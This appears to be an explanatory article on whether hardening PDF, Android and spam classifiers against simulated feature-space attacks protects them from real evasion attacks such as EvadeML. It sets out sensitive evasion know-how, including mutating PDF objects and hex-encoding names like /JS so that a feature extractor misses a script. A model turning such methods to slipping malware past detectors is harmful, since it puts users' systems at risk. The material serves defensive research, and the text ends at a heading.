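# Does Hardening a Classifier Against Feature-Space Attacks Protect It From Real Evasion Attacks?

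## What feature-space and real evasion attacks are, and how transfer is tested

In an evasion attack, an attacker changes a malicious item to get it past a machine-learning classifier, without changing the classifier itself. Spam filters, malware detectors and fraud detectors all face such attacks. The usual defence is to simulate the attacks during training and teach the classifier to recognise the results. Most simulations change only the numbers that the classifier takes as input, but a real attacker has to change an email, program or document that must still work afterwards. Researchers have therefore had to test, one kind of item at a time, whether a classifier hardened against simulated attacks also withstands real ones.

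### From a file to a list of numbers

A PDF file can run a malicious script when someone opens it. The file is a collection of objects (pages, fonts, images, scripts) that refer to one another, and these references can be reduced to a tree. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) uses a detector called SL2013, which checks that tree for 6,087 common paths. Each path is one feature, with the value 1 if the file contains the path and 0 if it doesn't. For example, the path /OpenAction/JS leads to a script that runs when someone opens the file.

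The feature mapping, written φ, turns a file e into these 6,087 zeros and ones, which form the feature vector x = φ(e). The classifier computes a score f(x) and labels the file malicious if the score is positive and benign if it is negative. Properties of the file that φ leaves out cannot affect the label.

In a realizable attack, which some papers call a problem-space attack, the attacker edits the file e to produce e′. The attack succeeds if the classifier labels φ(e′) benign and e′ still delivers its malicious payload. EvadeML, the main realizable attack in the study by Tong and colleagues, inserts, deletes and swaps PDF objects at random. It runs each variant in a sandbox (an isolated machine) to check whether the malicious behaviour survives, then generates the next round of variants from the most promising ones.

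A feature-space attack changes the entries of the feature vector x directly, without using a file. For example, changing /OpenAction/JS from 1 to 0 may well lower the score, but a PDF without that path may no longer be able to launch its script.

Turning an altered vector back into a working file is hard because φ discards information and has no inverse. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, call this the inverse mapping problem. They explain that for Android apps, changing a feature from 0 to 1 means adding the corresponding code or permission, while changing it from 1 to 0 may mean removing something the malware needs. Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, write that an attacker altering a Windows program has to preserve its file format, its ability to run and its malicious behaviour.

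Some feature vectors correspond to no file that a simple edit could produce. Tong and colleagues give the example of adding an object to a PDF, which must make the file larger if nothing else changes. If an attack turns on the object's feature but lowers the file-size feature, the attacker may be unable to build a matching file. Tong and colleagues also point out that the size of a change to the vector is a poor guide to how much it damages the malware. An attacker can insert many instructions that do nothing, which changes the vector a lot but leaves the malware intact, whereas removing one JavaScript tag can disable it.

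A constrained feature-space attack falls between an unconstrained feature-space attack and a real evasion attack. It still edits numbers, but the result must satisfy rules that someone has written in advance about which values can occur together. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) observes that if the rules captured everything that holds in the domain, every vector that satisfied them could occur in reality.

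### Where the idealised attacker came from

The feature-space attack model began in spam filtering, where features are unusually close to the real objects they describe. If a feature records whether a message contains a certain word, the spammer can change the feature by adding or removing that word.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The adversary incurs a penalty for each feature it changes and receives a fixed gain if the message gets through. Its best strategy is to find the changes with the smallest total penalty that make the classifier label the message innocent, and to make them only if that penalty is less than the gain. In one scenario, the penalty was 1 per added word and the gain was 20, which allowed about twenty extra words. On a collection with 481 spam messages, a standard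 naive Bayes filter missed 94 before the adversary added words and all 481 afterward. A filter that took the adversary's strategy into account missed 93, but the adversary in this test used exactly the strategy and penalties that the filter's designers had assumed.

Dalvi and colleagues also assumed that the adversary knew the classifier completely. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, replaced that assumption with an attacker who sends probe messages and watches which ones the filter blocks. They also gave the attacker's preferences the form that later work kept. Their attacker has an ideal instance, xᵃ, the one it would submit if there were no detector. In spam this is the email with the best sales pitch. Any other instance x costs

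a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

where aᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit. Deleting the product's name from the email would carry a high aᵢ, and deleting most other words a low one. The attacker looks for the instance with the lowest a(x) among those the classifier labels innocent. When every aᵢ equals 1 and the features are words, the cost is simply the number of words added or obscured.

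Lowd and Meek tried the attack on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. When it succeeded, disguising a spam message took a median of 23 word changes against a naive Bayes filter and 10 against a maximum-entropy filter (another linear model). The filters had almost 290,000 features, but the attacker was given only a dictionary of 23,000 English words, because many of the other features could not be manipulated directly or were not easy to guess. So even for spam, the model had to restrict the attacker to a subset of the features. Lowd and Meek acknowledged that letting the attacker query arbitrary instances and assign a cost to each was an idealisation, since in some domains the mapping from object to instance may be hard to determine. They set that problem aside.

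Their attacker is content to get just past the detector. Many real attack tools aim to look as benign as possible, and a later version of the model builds this in by adding the score and the cost together. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, introduced the objective, and Tong and colleagues used it for PDFs in this form:

minimise f(x) + λ·c(x_M, x)

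Here x_M is the feature vector of the original malicious file, c is the cost of moving from x_M to x, and λ sets how heavily the attacker weighs that cost. The original malware replaces the ideal instance, on the assumption that its maker would have preferred to send the file in the training set. Tong and colleagues defined c as the sum of squared differences between the two vectors. For binary features, this is the number of features flipped, so a flip benefits the attacker when it lowers the score by more than λ. A smaller λ therefore means a stronger attacker. At λ = 0.005, a flip needs to lower the score by only a tenth as much as at λ = 0.05.

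### Why defenders trained against it

This objective is easy to optimize. If the score is linear, f(x) = w·x + b, and the features can take any real value, the attacker's best move has the closed form x = x_M − w/(2λ). For 0/1 features, the attacker can use a simple search called coordinate greedy. It picks a feature at random, sets it to whichever value improves the objective most, and repeats until the objective stops improving. It then restarts from other random points in case it got stuck at a local optimum. Once someone has extracted the malware's features, neither method requires a PDF, a sandbox, or a copy of the malware.

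Dyrmishi and colleagues measured how much time feature-space attacks save. For Windows malware, the standard feature-space method, projected gradient descent (PGD), took 0.002 seconds per example. AIMED, which modifies actual Windows programs, took 45.3 seconds, or 22,650 times as long. At those rates, generating ten thousand examples one after another would take 20 seconds with PGD and more than five days with AIMED. The gap was smaller for botnet traffic, where PGD took 0.12 seconds and a constrained attack called FENCE took 0.95. Handling real files explains only part of the extra time for malware, because MoEvA2, a constrained attack that works on the features alone, still took 36 seconds per example.

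Constrained attacks and attacks on real malware also take more engineering work than PGD, in addition to running longer. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that PGD is part of standard software libraries. A constrained attack usually needs a domain expert to write the rules, and an attack on real malware needs an isolated environment so that it doesn't infect the defender's own machine. The slow attacks are also harder to use in training. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) describes defences that compute PGD examples within each training step, but for MalGuise, an attack that rewrites the malware program, the defender had to generate the examples before training began. A search over real programs may also find nothing, because a detector may correctly label every working variant of a given piece of malware. *Phantomware* (2026) formally concludes from this that no attack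 algorithm can guarantee an evading sample for every detector and every piece of malware.

### Adversarial retraining and adversarial training

Defenders put the simulated attacks to use in two closely related ways. The more general is adversarial retraining, which Tong and colleagues carried out as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the original data.
2. Run the attack against that classifier from each malicious training item, and record the feature vectors that result.
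3. Add the new vectors to the training data, labelled malicious, drop duplicates, and train again.
4. Return to step 2 with the new classifier, and stop when the attack yields nothing new or after a fixed number of rounds.

When Li and colleagues ran the loop until the attack had nothing to add, it ended after 5 to 20 rounds in their experiments. They also proved a modest guarantee for that case. When the loop stops, the training data already contains the attack's best response to the current classifier for every malicious item. The training loss therefore includes the loss the attack would cause, plus the loss on the rest of the data, so it can't be smaller than the loss of the best possible classifier facing that attack. Reducing the training loss thus lowers an upper bound on the adversarial loss.

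The guarantee covers only the attack used inside the loop. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it fails if actual attackers find better solutions than the approximate search does, and it does not cover an attacker with a different set of moves. The loop can use any attack that returns feature vectors. Using a feature-space attack in step 2 gives feature-space hardening, while using EvadeML there and applying φ to the files it produces gives realizable-attack hardening.

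Adversarial training, the method that became standard for neural networks, generates fresh attacks throughout training instead of between complete rounds. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner part, the attacker takes the model's parameters θ and an example x with true label y, and looks for the change δ in a permitted set S that makes the loss L largest. In the outer part, the defender adjusts θ to make that worst-case loss small on average (the E) over the data. PGD is the usual way to approximate the inner part. It takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss, and after each step moves the example back inside the permitted set if it has left.

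If the loss is small for every change in S, no permitted attack fools the model. Mądry and colleagues could not prove that PGD finds the change in S with the highest loss. But when they restarted PGD from many random points, it kept reaching losses of similar size, so they conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would do no better.

For the running example, the more pressing issue is which changes S should allow. In image work, S typically allows every pixel to shift by a small amount. McFadden and colleagues apply the same min-max problem to malware, with S defined as the modifications that preserve the program's function. The mathematics therefore doesn't limit adversarial training to feature-space attacks. Defenders chose feature-space sets because the set of real, function-preserving modifications takes a lot of computation to search. Whether robustness over a feature-space set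 implies robustness over the real one depends on how the two sets are related.

### How to test a stand-in attack

Tong and colleagues describe a procedure for checking whether a convenient attack is good enough to use for hardening. The defender hardens a classifier against the convenient attack, called the proxy attack, then tests the hardened classifier with the target attack, which is the one the defender is worried about. The defender records the classifier's evasion robustness, which is the share of attacked items it still labels correctly. For comparison, the defender hardens a second classifier directly against the target attack and tests it the same way.

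The target attack has to be run again on each hardened classifier. Evasive PDFs made against the original detector exploit that detector's weaknesses. A hardened detector might catch all of them and still have new weaknesses that EvadeML would find within a few generations. Tong and colleagues model this as a game in which the defender moves first and the attacker responds to the classifier in place, and a test that reused old PDFs would leave out that response.

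The comparison classifier, which is hardened directly on the target attack, shows how much protection was achievable. Suppose feature-space hardening raises a detector's evasion robustness from 10% to 60%. If direct hardening reaches 95%, feature-space hardening has fallen well short. If direct hardening reaches only 62%, the target attack is hard to stop with this detector, and feature-space hardening did nearly as well as possible. In the PDF experiments, feature-space hardening either fell far short or matched direct hardening, depending on the detector.

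A classifier can also score high on robustness by labelling everything malicious, so a test has to include benign files. In the Android competition that *DeepTrust* (2025) describes, the organisers measure a detector's robustness only if it flags no more than 1% of benign apps.

It is harder to decide how much work to allow each attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues first gave the realistic and unrealistic attacks the same number of training examples, which isolates the effect of the examples' quality. But a defender could generate thousands of PGD examples in the computing time it takes to modify one Windows program, and a comparison using equal numbers ignores that advantage. The researchers therefore also tested whether robustness kept rising as the number of unrealistic examples grew, or levelled off below the robustness achieved with the realistic attack.

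Even a careful test of this sort covers only one target attack. EvadeML is one search with a limited budget, and a different search might succeed where it fails. Tong and colleagues therefore separately test a second property, which they call generalizability. The defender hardens the classifier against a single attack, either feature-space or realizable, and then runs a collection of target attacks on it. A classifier hardened on EvadeML has an advantage when tested on EvadeML, because its defender knew the attack and its settings in advance, but it loses that advantage against attacks that weren't used in its training. A classifier hardened on a feature-space proxy can therefore do worse than the EvadeML-hardened one against EvadeML but better against the wider collection.

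## When robustness to feature changes implies robustness to real changes

A defender would rather know that no real attack can succeed, including attacks nobody has written yet, than test attacks one at a time. Robustness in feature space guarantees this under two conditions, but limiting feature changes by distance usually violates one of them.

### The coverage argument

Take one malicious file e. An attacker can edit it in many ways that keep it working, and each edited version e′ has a feature vector φ(e′). These vectors form the reachable set, R(e). The proxy attack has its own collection of vectors that it may produce, P(e). For example, P(e) might contain every vector that differs from φ(e) in at most ten features. The argument has two premises:

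1. The classifier labels every vector in P(e) malicious.
2. R(e) lies inside P(e).

The classifier therefore labels every vector in R(e) malicious, so no real attack starting from e can succeed. This holds however well the attacker searches, however many queries they make, and whether or not they know the model.

A larger P(e) makes the second premise easier to satisfy but the first harder, because the classifier has to flag more vectors and still let benign files through. Both premises also have to hold for every malicious file the detector will scan, including files that weren't in the training data.

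The premises are sufficient for protection but not necessary. A classifier may label all of R(e) correctly even if P(e) misses part of it. Hardening then still protects against real attacks, but the defender can learn this only by testing one attack at a time.

### A toy detector

A detector with three features is enough to show what happens when the second premise fails. It computes

score = 3·(script) + 1·(odd metadata) − 1·(number of benign objects)

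and flags a file if the score is above 0. The first two features are 0 or 1. Benign objects are items such as fonts that are common in harmless PDFs. The malicious file has a script, odd metadata and no benign objects, so it scores 4. Each unit of change costs 1, as in the cost function of Lowd and Meek with every price set to 1.

The idealised attacker evades with two changes. Deleting the script lowers the score to 1, and cleaning up the metadata lowers it to 0. But the script carried the payload, so the resulting file is harmless. The real attacker keeps the script, cleans up the metadata and adds three benign objects, which also brings the score to 0. These four changes leave the payload intact.

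Suppose the defender now secures the detector against every vector within two changes of the malicious file, by lowering the threshold until the detector flags them all. The lowest score among these vectors is 0, so the detector has to flag everything above −1. The real attacker adds one more object and gets through. Raising the limit to four changes doesn't solve the problem:

| Changes the defender guards against | Detector flags scores above | Changes the real attacker needs | Script-free files with clean metadata that the detector now flags |
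|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | None |
| Up to 2 | −1 | 5 | Those with no benign objects |
| Up to 4 | −3 | 7 | Those with 0, 1 or 2 benign objects |

Hardening makes the real attack longer, so some of the protection transfers. But the attacker can add another benign object with almost no effort, and lowering the threshold makes the classifier flag plain, harmless documents. The feature vectors that push the threshold down all lack a script, which this malware needs to work. Retraining the weights as well might work better than only moving the threshold.

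If the defender knew that the script had to stay, they could describe the reachable set exactly as files with script equal to 1, either kind of metadata, and any number of benign objects. If the detector subtracts points for benign objects, an attacker can evade it by adding enough of them. Flagging every file with a script would stop all of these attacks, but it would also flag harmless files that contain scripts. Monotone classifiers also prevent evasion through added content, because adding content can never lower the score.

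### What a real attack has to satisfy

For real file formats, nobody can write down the reachable set so neatly. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, gave a general description of it, mostly with software in mind. They write a real attack as a sequence of edits T that turns the file e into T(e), subject to four constraints:

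- The attacker can use only the available transformations, meaning the edits it can carry out automatically. Some attackers can add code to a program but can't safely remove any.
- The edits must preserve semantics. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the definition relies on a set of tests that e and T(e) must both pass with the same result.
- The result must be plausible, so that a person who inspects it would take it for a normal file, app or image.
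- The attack must be robust to preprocessing. If the defender strips out unused code before classifying a program, for example, the attack can't depend on unused code.

Pierazzi and colleagues write Γ for the four constraints together, and T(e) ⊨ Γ when the edited file satisfies them. EvadeML tests the semantics constraint with its sandbox check, and counts a file as plausible if a PDF reader can open it. EvadeML isn't robust to a defender who removes unreliable features, such as the presence of font objects.

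Each constraint makes the reachable set smaller, so a defender who assumes too many of them will leave out real attacks. An attacker can ignore plausibility if no analyst will open the file. The preprocessing constraint is also stricter than many attackers need. It requires the cleaning step to leave the file completely unchanged, but a partly cleaned file might still evade detection. In the later journal version, *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*, Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) replace robustness to preprocessing with "absent artifacts."

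### Side-effect features

An attacker who changes one feature of a real object often has to change others along with it. Suppose the attacker wants a program to contain a particular API call (a request to the operating system or a library). The call needs valid parameters and an import, and either of these may register as a further feature. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features and write them as a vector η. If x is the original feature vector and δ is the change the attacker wanted, the finished file has the vector

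φ(T(e)) = x + δ + η

For software, the attacker generally can't calculate the side effects, η, in advance, and inserting the same code into two programs can produce different side effects. Pierazzi and colleagues put η at zero for pixel changes to images, close to zero for EvadeML, and non-zero for code transplanted between Android apps.

The side effects η can raise or lower the score. If δ already gives the lowest score that the feature-space rules permit, and those rules allow every real change, the finished file can't score lower. But if δ only just crosses the decision boundary, η may push the file back to the malicious side or further into the benign one. Feature-space hardening also adds x + δ to the training data, while the attacker's file has features x + δ + η, and the classifier may treat the two differently.

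Attackers can avoid inverting φ by starting from real edits. EvadeML mutates a PDF and then scores the resulting file with the classifier, so the score reflects any side effects of the mutation. McFadden and colleagues describe attacks on programs using pieces of code taken from real applications, where each piece's effect on the features is known.

### The two theorems

A defender can also write rules for feature changes directly, such as "this feature may go from 0 to 1 but not back". Pierazzi and colleagues call these rules Ω, and write δ ⊨ Ω when a change δ obeys them. Their theorems assume that Γ determines Ω, meaning that whenever an attacker produces a valid real object, the change in its feature vector obeys Ω.

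Theorem 1 gives a necessary condition. A real attack on e can exist only if

there is a δ ⊨ Ω such that f(x + δ) < 0

where a negative score means benign. The proof is short. Suppose T is a successful real attack, and let δ† = φ(T(e)) − x be the total change it makes to the features, side effects included. T(e) satisfies Γ, so δ† obeys Ω. Since T(e) evades the classifier, f(x + δ†) < 0. So δ† is a successful feature-space attack. If no such attack exists, no real attack exists either.

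That last sentence restates the coverage argument, with P(e) as the set of all x + δ where δ satisfies Ω. The second premise, that R(e) lies inside P(e), follows from the assumption that Γ determines Ω.

Theorem 2 gives a sufficient condition. A real attack exists if the condition in Theorem 1 holds and, in addition,

for every δ ⊨ Ω there is a T such that T(e) ⊨ Γ and φ(T(e)) = x + δ

The attacker must be able to make every permitted feature change exactly on the real object, with no side effects left over. An attacker who can change each feature independently can build any permitted change one feature at a time. Digital images come close to this, because an attacker can set each pixel independently. An attack exists if even one evading feature change has a matching edit to the real object, but Pierazzi and colleagues require an edit for every permitted change because the attacker might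 not know which edit works.

They add that if the condition holds only for some features, the attacker can search only those. Lowd and Meek's spam attack similarly used only a dictionary of English words.

When the conditions of both theorems hold, the permitted vectors and the reachable vectors are the same, so a feature-space test correctly shows whether real attacks can succeed. When only the assumption behind Theorem 1 holds, a detector that withstands every permitted feature change is still safe from real attacks. But a successful feature-space attack may produce a vector that no working file has, which makes it a false alarm.

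### Real attacks outside the distance limit

A distance limit usually breaks the assumption behind Theorem 1. The rule "at most ten features may change" follows from Γ only if every working variant of the file changes at most ten features. For digital images, Pierazzi and colleagues treat a limit on pixel changes as a real constraint because it keeps the picture recognisable and the change hard to see. Documents and programs have no comparable reason for a limit, since malware padded with do-nothing instructions still works. Pierazzi and colleagues' Android attack evaded a detector designed to make attackers change more features, and they concluded that counting feature changes overestimates the detector's robustness.

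*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), on attacks against industrial intrusion detectors, credits their formalisation with explaining why feature-space success rates overestimate realisable ones. This claim can fail when the feature-space attacker has a distance limit. Against the toy detector that guards against two changes, a feature-space attacker limited to two changes never succeeds, but the real attacker succeeds with five.

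Feature-space distance can also overstate how much a change hinders the attacker. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) studies attackers who swap one feature for another that does the same job. A spammer can write "cash" instead of "money", or misspell "clearance" as "claerance". In a Unix script, `cat file1 > file2` copies a file just as `cp file1 file2` does.

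If each word is a feature with price 1, replacing "money" with "cash" costs 2, because one feature goes from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The email still makes the same offer, so the real cost to the spammer is close to zero. Li and Vorobeychik therefore gave each feature i a class Fᵢ of acceptable substitutes and changed the cost to

c(x′, xᴬ) = Σᵢ min aᵢ |x′ⱼ − xᵢᴬ|

where xᴬ is the ideal instance and the minimum runs over the features j in Fᵢ whose values have changed. For "money", which was present in the ideal email, the newly added "cash" is a changed feature with value 1, so the difference is 0. For "cash", which was absent, the deleted "money" has value 0, and the difference is again 0. The swap is free. Deleting "money" without replacing it still costs 1, and so does adding "cash" while keeping "money".

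The choice of cost formula matters because the modeled attacker gives up and sends its ideal email if every evasion it finds exceeds its budget. With a budget of 5, one of the settings in the experiments, the attacker can make two such swaps if cost is measured by distance, but any number under the new formula. In simulations on the Enron email collection with letter substitutions, the new formula gave much lower attack costs, and the gap widened as the classes of substitutes grew. A defender who relies on distance will therefore expect many attackers to give up when they could evade within their budget.

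Li and Vorobeychik found that the usual practice of discarding less informative features makes it easier to evade a classifier by substituting words. If a filter keeps "money" as a feature and drops "cash", a spammer who replaces "money" with "cash" removes evidence of spam without adding any. Li and Vorobeychik trained naive Bayes, two kinds of support vector machine and a neural network on Enron data, using 5 to 1,000 features. Reaching the lowest error generally took more features with an attacker present than without one.

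One of their remedies changes the feature mapping by replacing each class of substitutes with a single feature that records whether any member is present, so swapping "money" for "cash" doesn't change the feature vector. This method often did significantly better than two earlier game-theoretic defences on the Enron data, but relatively poorly on another collection, Ling-spam. It also protects only against substitutes the defender has put in the same class.

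### Vectors that training missed

Even if P(e) contains every reachable vector, the classifier has to classify all of them correctly, and retraining adds only the vectors that the attack finds. Tong and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that their coordinate-greedy search comes close to the best attack, but finding the best attack from each file is different from checking every vector around it.

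Their attacker also pays a penalty for distance instead of facing a fixed limit, so P(e) has no explicit edge, but the objective implies one if the search finds the true minimum. For a given malicious file, Q* is the minimum of f(x) + λ·c(x_M, x). If a vector x evades, f(x) is negative, so λ·c(x_M, x) must be greater than Q*, and the cost c(x_M, x) must be greater than Q*/λ. When Q* is positive, the classifier is safe up to that cost and may fail beyond it. If the search misses the true minimum, the calculated edge may be too far out.

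This bound applies to one file at a time, and the defender has to hope that the classifier behaves similarly around new malware.

### Impossible vectors that cost accuracy

Making P(e) very large to guarantee coverage can cause a detector to flag harmless files. The toy detector had to flag harmless documents in order to flag script-free vectors that the malware could never have. Tong and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they lowered λ to strengthen the feature-space attacker for the SL2013 detector. Robustness to EvadeML rose slightly, but performance on unattacked files fell substantially. Lowering λ makes the attacker stronger in every direction, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of impossible vectors from the effect of possible ones.

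Network traffic gives a more extreme case. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) tests intrusion detectors by moving the features of a malicious network flow (a record summarising a connection) towards those of the average benign flow. The attack corrects impossible values, such as negative byte counts and fractional packet counts, but a real attacker still might not be able to produce the flow. At full strength, the attack sets every feature it can change to the benign average. Training a detector on these full-strength flows would teach it to treat typical values for harmless traffic as signs of an attack.

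Trying to recover accuracy lost to hardening can make the classifier's robustness less likely to transfer to real attacks. To keep false alarms down, the defender may use a smaller limit on feature changes or a weaker proxy attack, and real attacks may then fall outside the region the classifier has learned to flag.

### Constraints that the parser does not enforce

Rules such as "the script must stay" remove impossible vectors from P(e) and so reduce the loss of accuracy. But the second premise then depends on the rules being true of the feature-extraction software as well as the malware.

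Tong and colleagues found a case where such a rule failed. Since version 1.2, the PDF specification has allowed characters in a name to be written as hexadecimal codes, so that /JS becomes /#4a#53. The two spellings are equivalent, but the feature extractor in Mimicus, a reimplementation of the PDFRate malware detector, did not recognise the second. They rewrote seven names in this way, including /JavaScript and /Action. The malicious code stayed in the file, but features that seemed essential to it disappeared from the feature vector. They also tested an attack that put scripts at paths missing from the lists of common paths used by SL2013 and its successor, Hidost.

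The same trick defeats the rule in the toy example. If the attacker writes the script's name in hexadecimal and the detector misses it, the script feature drops to 0 while the payload still runs. Cleaning up the metadata then brings the score to 0. A working file now has the same vector that the idealised attacker reached by deleting the script. A detector that flags every file with a script would let this file through. The detector hardened against all vectors within two changes would flag it, but adding one benign object would get the file past that detector too.

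## PDF detectors hardened in feature space and attacked with EvadeML

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) observed in *Hardening Classifiers against Evasion* that nearly every method for building evasion-resistant classifiers relied on feature-space attacks, and that nobody had checked how well those attacks represent real ones. Tong and colleagues checked this on four PDF malware detectors and presented the finished study at the USENIX Security conference in August 2019. Feature-space hardening worked completely on one detector and only partly on two others, while the fourth resisted EvadeML without hardening.

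### The four detectors

SL2013 and its successor Hidost classify PDFs by their structure alone. SL2013's developers found more than 9 million different structural paths in 658,763 PDFs and kept the 6,087 that occurred in at least 1,000 files. The detector classified 99.8% of test files correctly and seemed hard to evade. When its developers disguised 5,000 malicious files in what they considered the strongest imaginable way, the number it missed rose from 28 to 30. Hidost merges paths that mean the same thing, which leaves 961 features and was meant to make evasion even harder.

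PDFRate uses features of a file's metadata and content, such as its size, author, and creation date, and how often and where certain keywords appear. Only 135 of its 202 features are publicly documented, so Tong and colleagues used the Mimicus version, which has only those 135. Mimicus rescales each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so the values are real numbers. Tong and colleagues also built a binary version, in which each of the 135 features is 0 or 1.

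All four detectors are support vector machines (SVMs), which score a file by comparing it with stored training examples. The score rises with similarity to malicious examples and falls with similarity to benign ones. With the settings Tong and colleagues gave for SL2013, the similarity of two files that differ in d features is e^(−0.0025d), which is 0.78 for 100 features and 0.08 for 1,000. Adding one evasive example to the training data can therefore affect the scores of files that differ from it in many features.

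### How EvadeML searches for a working evasion

*Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) introduced EvadeML, which tests detectors by simulating an attacker who can submit files and see their scores but doesn't know the detector's features, training data or algorithm. EvadeML deletes objects from the malware and uses a sandbox to identify the files that no longer work. Earlier researchers had often assumed that attackers could only add content, because deleting anything would probably break the malware.

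The search method is called genetic programming. In the setup used by Tong and colleagues, each search proceeds as follows:

1. EvadeML reads a malicious PDF, called the seed, into its tree of objects and makes 48 variants. Each object has a 10% chance of being mutated. A mutation deletes the object, inserts an object from a benign PDF after it, or replaces it with one. The benign material comes from three files that the detector scores as especially harmless.
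2. A sandbox called Cuckoo opens each variant in a virtual machine and looks for known signs of malware, such as suspicious system calls or network traffic. The detector scores the same variant.
3. If a variant still behaves maliciously and scores below 0, the attack has succeeded and the search stops.
4. Otherwise, EvadeML selects the variants with the best scores, replaces any broken ones with other variants or the original seed, and mutates the new set.
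5. After 20 generations without success, it gives up.

A search therefore tries about a thousand variants at most. EvadeML also saves the sequence of edits that worked, or came closest to working, and tries it on later seeds. PDFs are similar enough in structure that one sequence often works on many files.

Xu and colleagues reported that EvadeML evaded PDFRate and a detector they called Hidost on all 500 of their seeds. That detector used 6,087 paths, so it was the one Tong and colleagues call SL2013. When Tong and colleagues repeated the attack on 100 of those seeds, the attack failed against SL2013 on 16. They traced the difference to a flaw in EvadeML's feature-extraction code, which they fixed for their own experiments. SL2013 was still weak after the fix, but the discrepancy shows that an error in feature extraction can distort a robustness score even when the attack edits real files.

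Xu and colleagues pointed out that the test gives stronger evidence that a detector is weak than that it is robust, since a skilled attacker might succeed with changes that a random search would miss. EvadeML's robustness figures are therefore best read as upper limits on robustness to real attackers.

### The simulated attacker and its budget

The feature-space attacker uses coordinate greedy search to minimise the objective introduced earlier, f(x) + λ·c(x_M, x). The search is harder against an SVM of this kind than against a linear classifier, because the effect of changing one feature depends on the values of the others. Even with random restarts, the search can miss two changes that lower the score only when made together.

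The setting λ limits how far the attacker will go. For binary features, suppose the attacker ends up with a vector x that differs from the original in k features. The result has to be at least as good for the attacker as changing nothing, so

f(x) + λk ≤ f(x_M), which gives k ≤ (f(x_M) − f(x)) / λ

An attack that lowers the score from 1 to −1 can change at most 40 features when λ is 0.05 and at most 400 when λ is 0.005. Tong and colleagues tried both values on SL2013.

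EvadeML has no equivalent of λ. It ranks working variants by their scores, so one with 300 changes ranks the same as one with three if their scores are equal. The defender therefore has no real penalty on changes from which to calculate λ.

### What hardening achieved

Xu and colleagues had selected 500 seeds from the Contagio archive of malicious PDFs, of which 400 were in the training data and 100 in the test data. Tong and colleagues drew 40 of the 400 at random for retraining and used the 100 test seeds to measure evasion robustness. The full training set contained 5,586 malicious and 4,476 benign files.

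Hardening SL2013 with EvadeML took about six days on two servers. After ten rounds, EvadeML could no longer produce an evasive variant of any of the 40 retraining seeds. This added at most 400 examples to a training set of about 10,000, yet the hardened detector withstood 96 of the 100 attacks on unseen seeds.

| Detector | Features | Original | Hardened in feature space | Hardened with EvadeML |
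|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 6,087, structural, binary | 16% | 62% | 96% |
| Hidost | 961, structural, binary | 2% | 70% | 98% |
| PDFRate, real-valued | 135, content and metadata | 2% | 100% | 96% |
| PDFRate, binary | 135, content and metadata | 100% | – | – |

Before hardening, 84 of 100 attacks got past SL2013 and 98 got past Hidost, so Hidost was no harder to evade despite its redesign. Feature-space hardening reduced these numbers to 38 and 30, while hardening with EvadeML reduced them to 4 and 2. For these two structural detectors, feature-space hardening therefore achieved a little over half of the improvement that EvadeML hardening did on SL2013, and about 70% of it on Hidost.

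Part of the remaining gap may arise because Tong and colleagues gave EvadeML the same benign PDFs in retraining and in testing. A detector hardened with EvadeML was therefore trained on malicious files padded with objects from the same documents that the test attack used. An attacker who took objects from other benign files might evade it more often.

Tong and colleagues also tried to make the feature-space attacker more realistic by varying the penalty for each change. Changing a feature that was at least as common in malicious files as in benign ones carried a penalty of 0.5, on the assumption that the malware might need it. Changing any other feature carried a penalty of 0.05. An SL2013 detector hardened against this attacker withstood only 10% of EvadeML's attacks, compared with 16% for the original detector. With 100 seeds, that drop could be chance, but varying the penalties clearly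 didn't help. A likely reason is that many features common in malware have nothing to do with how it works. Tong and colleagues give the example of whether a PDF names an author, which malware writers often don't bother with. EvadeML can alter such features freely, but the simulated attacker probably left many of them alone because the penalty for changing them was ten times higher.

### Detections lost at low false-positive rates

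Hardening also affected how well the detectors classified files that nobody had tried to disguise. Tong and colleagues tested this on 5,276 malicious and 4,459 benign files. They summarised the results with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one.

Feature-space hardening reduced AUC only slightly, leaving SL2013 above 99% and Hidost above 99.9%. But both detectors caught fewer malicious files when the threshold was set to keep false alarms rare. For Hidost, this loss appeared at false-positive rates below 1%. Hardening with EvadeML kept the AUC of both detectors above 99.9% and improved Hidost's detection rate at false-positive rates close to zero.

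The AUC averages the detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, so it can hide a serious loss below 1%, which is only a hundredth of that range. A detector could miss a tenth of all malware at false-positive rates below 1% and still have an AUC of 99.9%, or miss all of it there and still have an AUC of 99%. Tong and colleagues considered the loss a concern because deployed detectors have to operate at low false-positive rates. A mail server that checks 100,000 harmless PDFs a day would block 1,000 of them at a rate of 1%.

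The loss also complicates the comparison of robustness. EvadeML counted a variant as evasive if it scored below 0, whichever detector it was attacking, but two detectors can raise different numbers of false alarms at that threshold. If feature-space hardening raised scores in general, that could account for some of the increase from 16% to 62%. A defender who then raised the threshold to remove the extra false alarms would lose some of the robustness too.

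### Why the content detector did better

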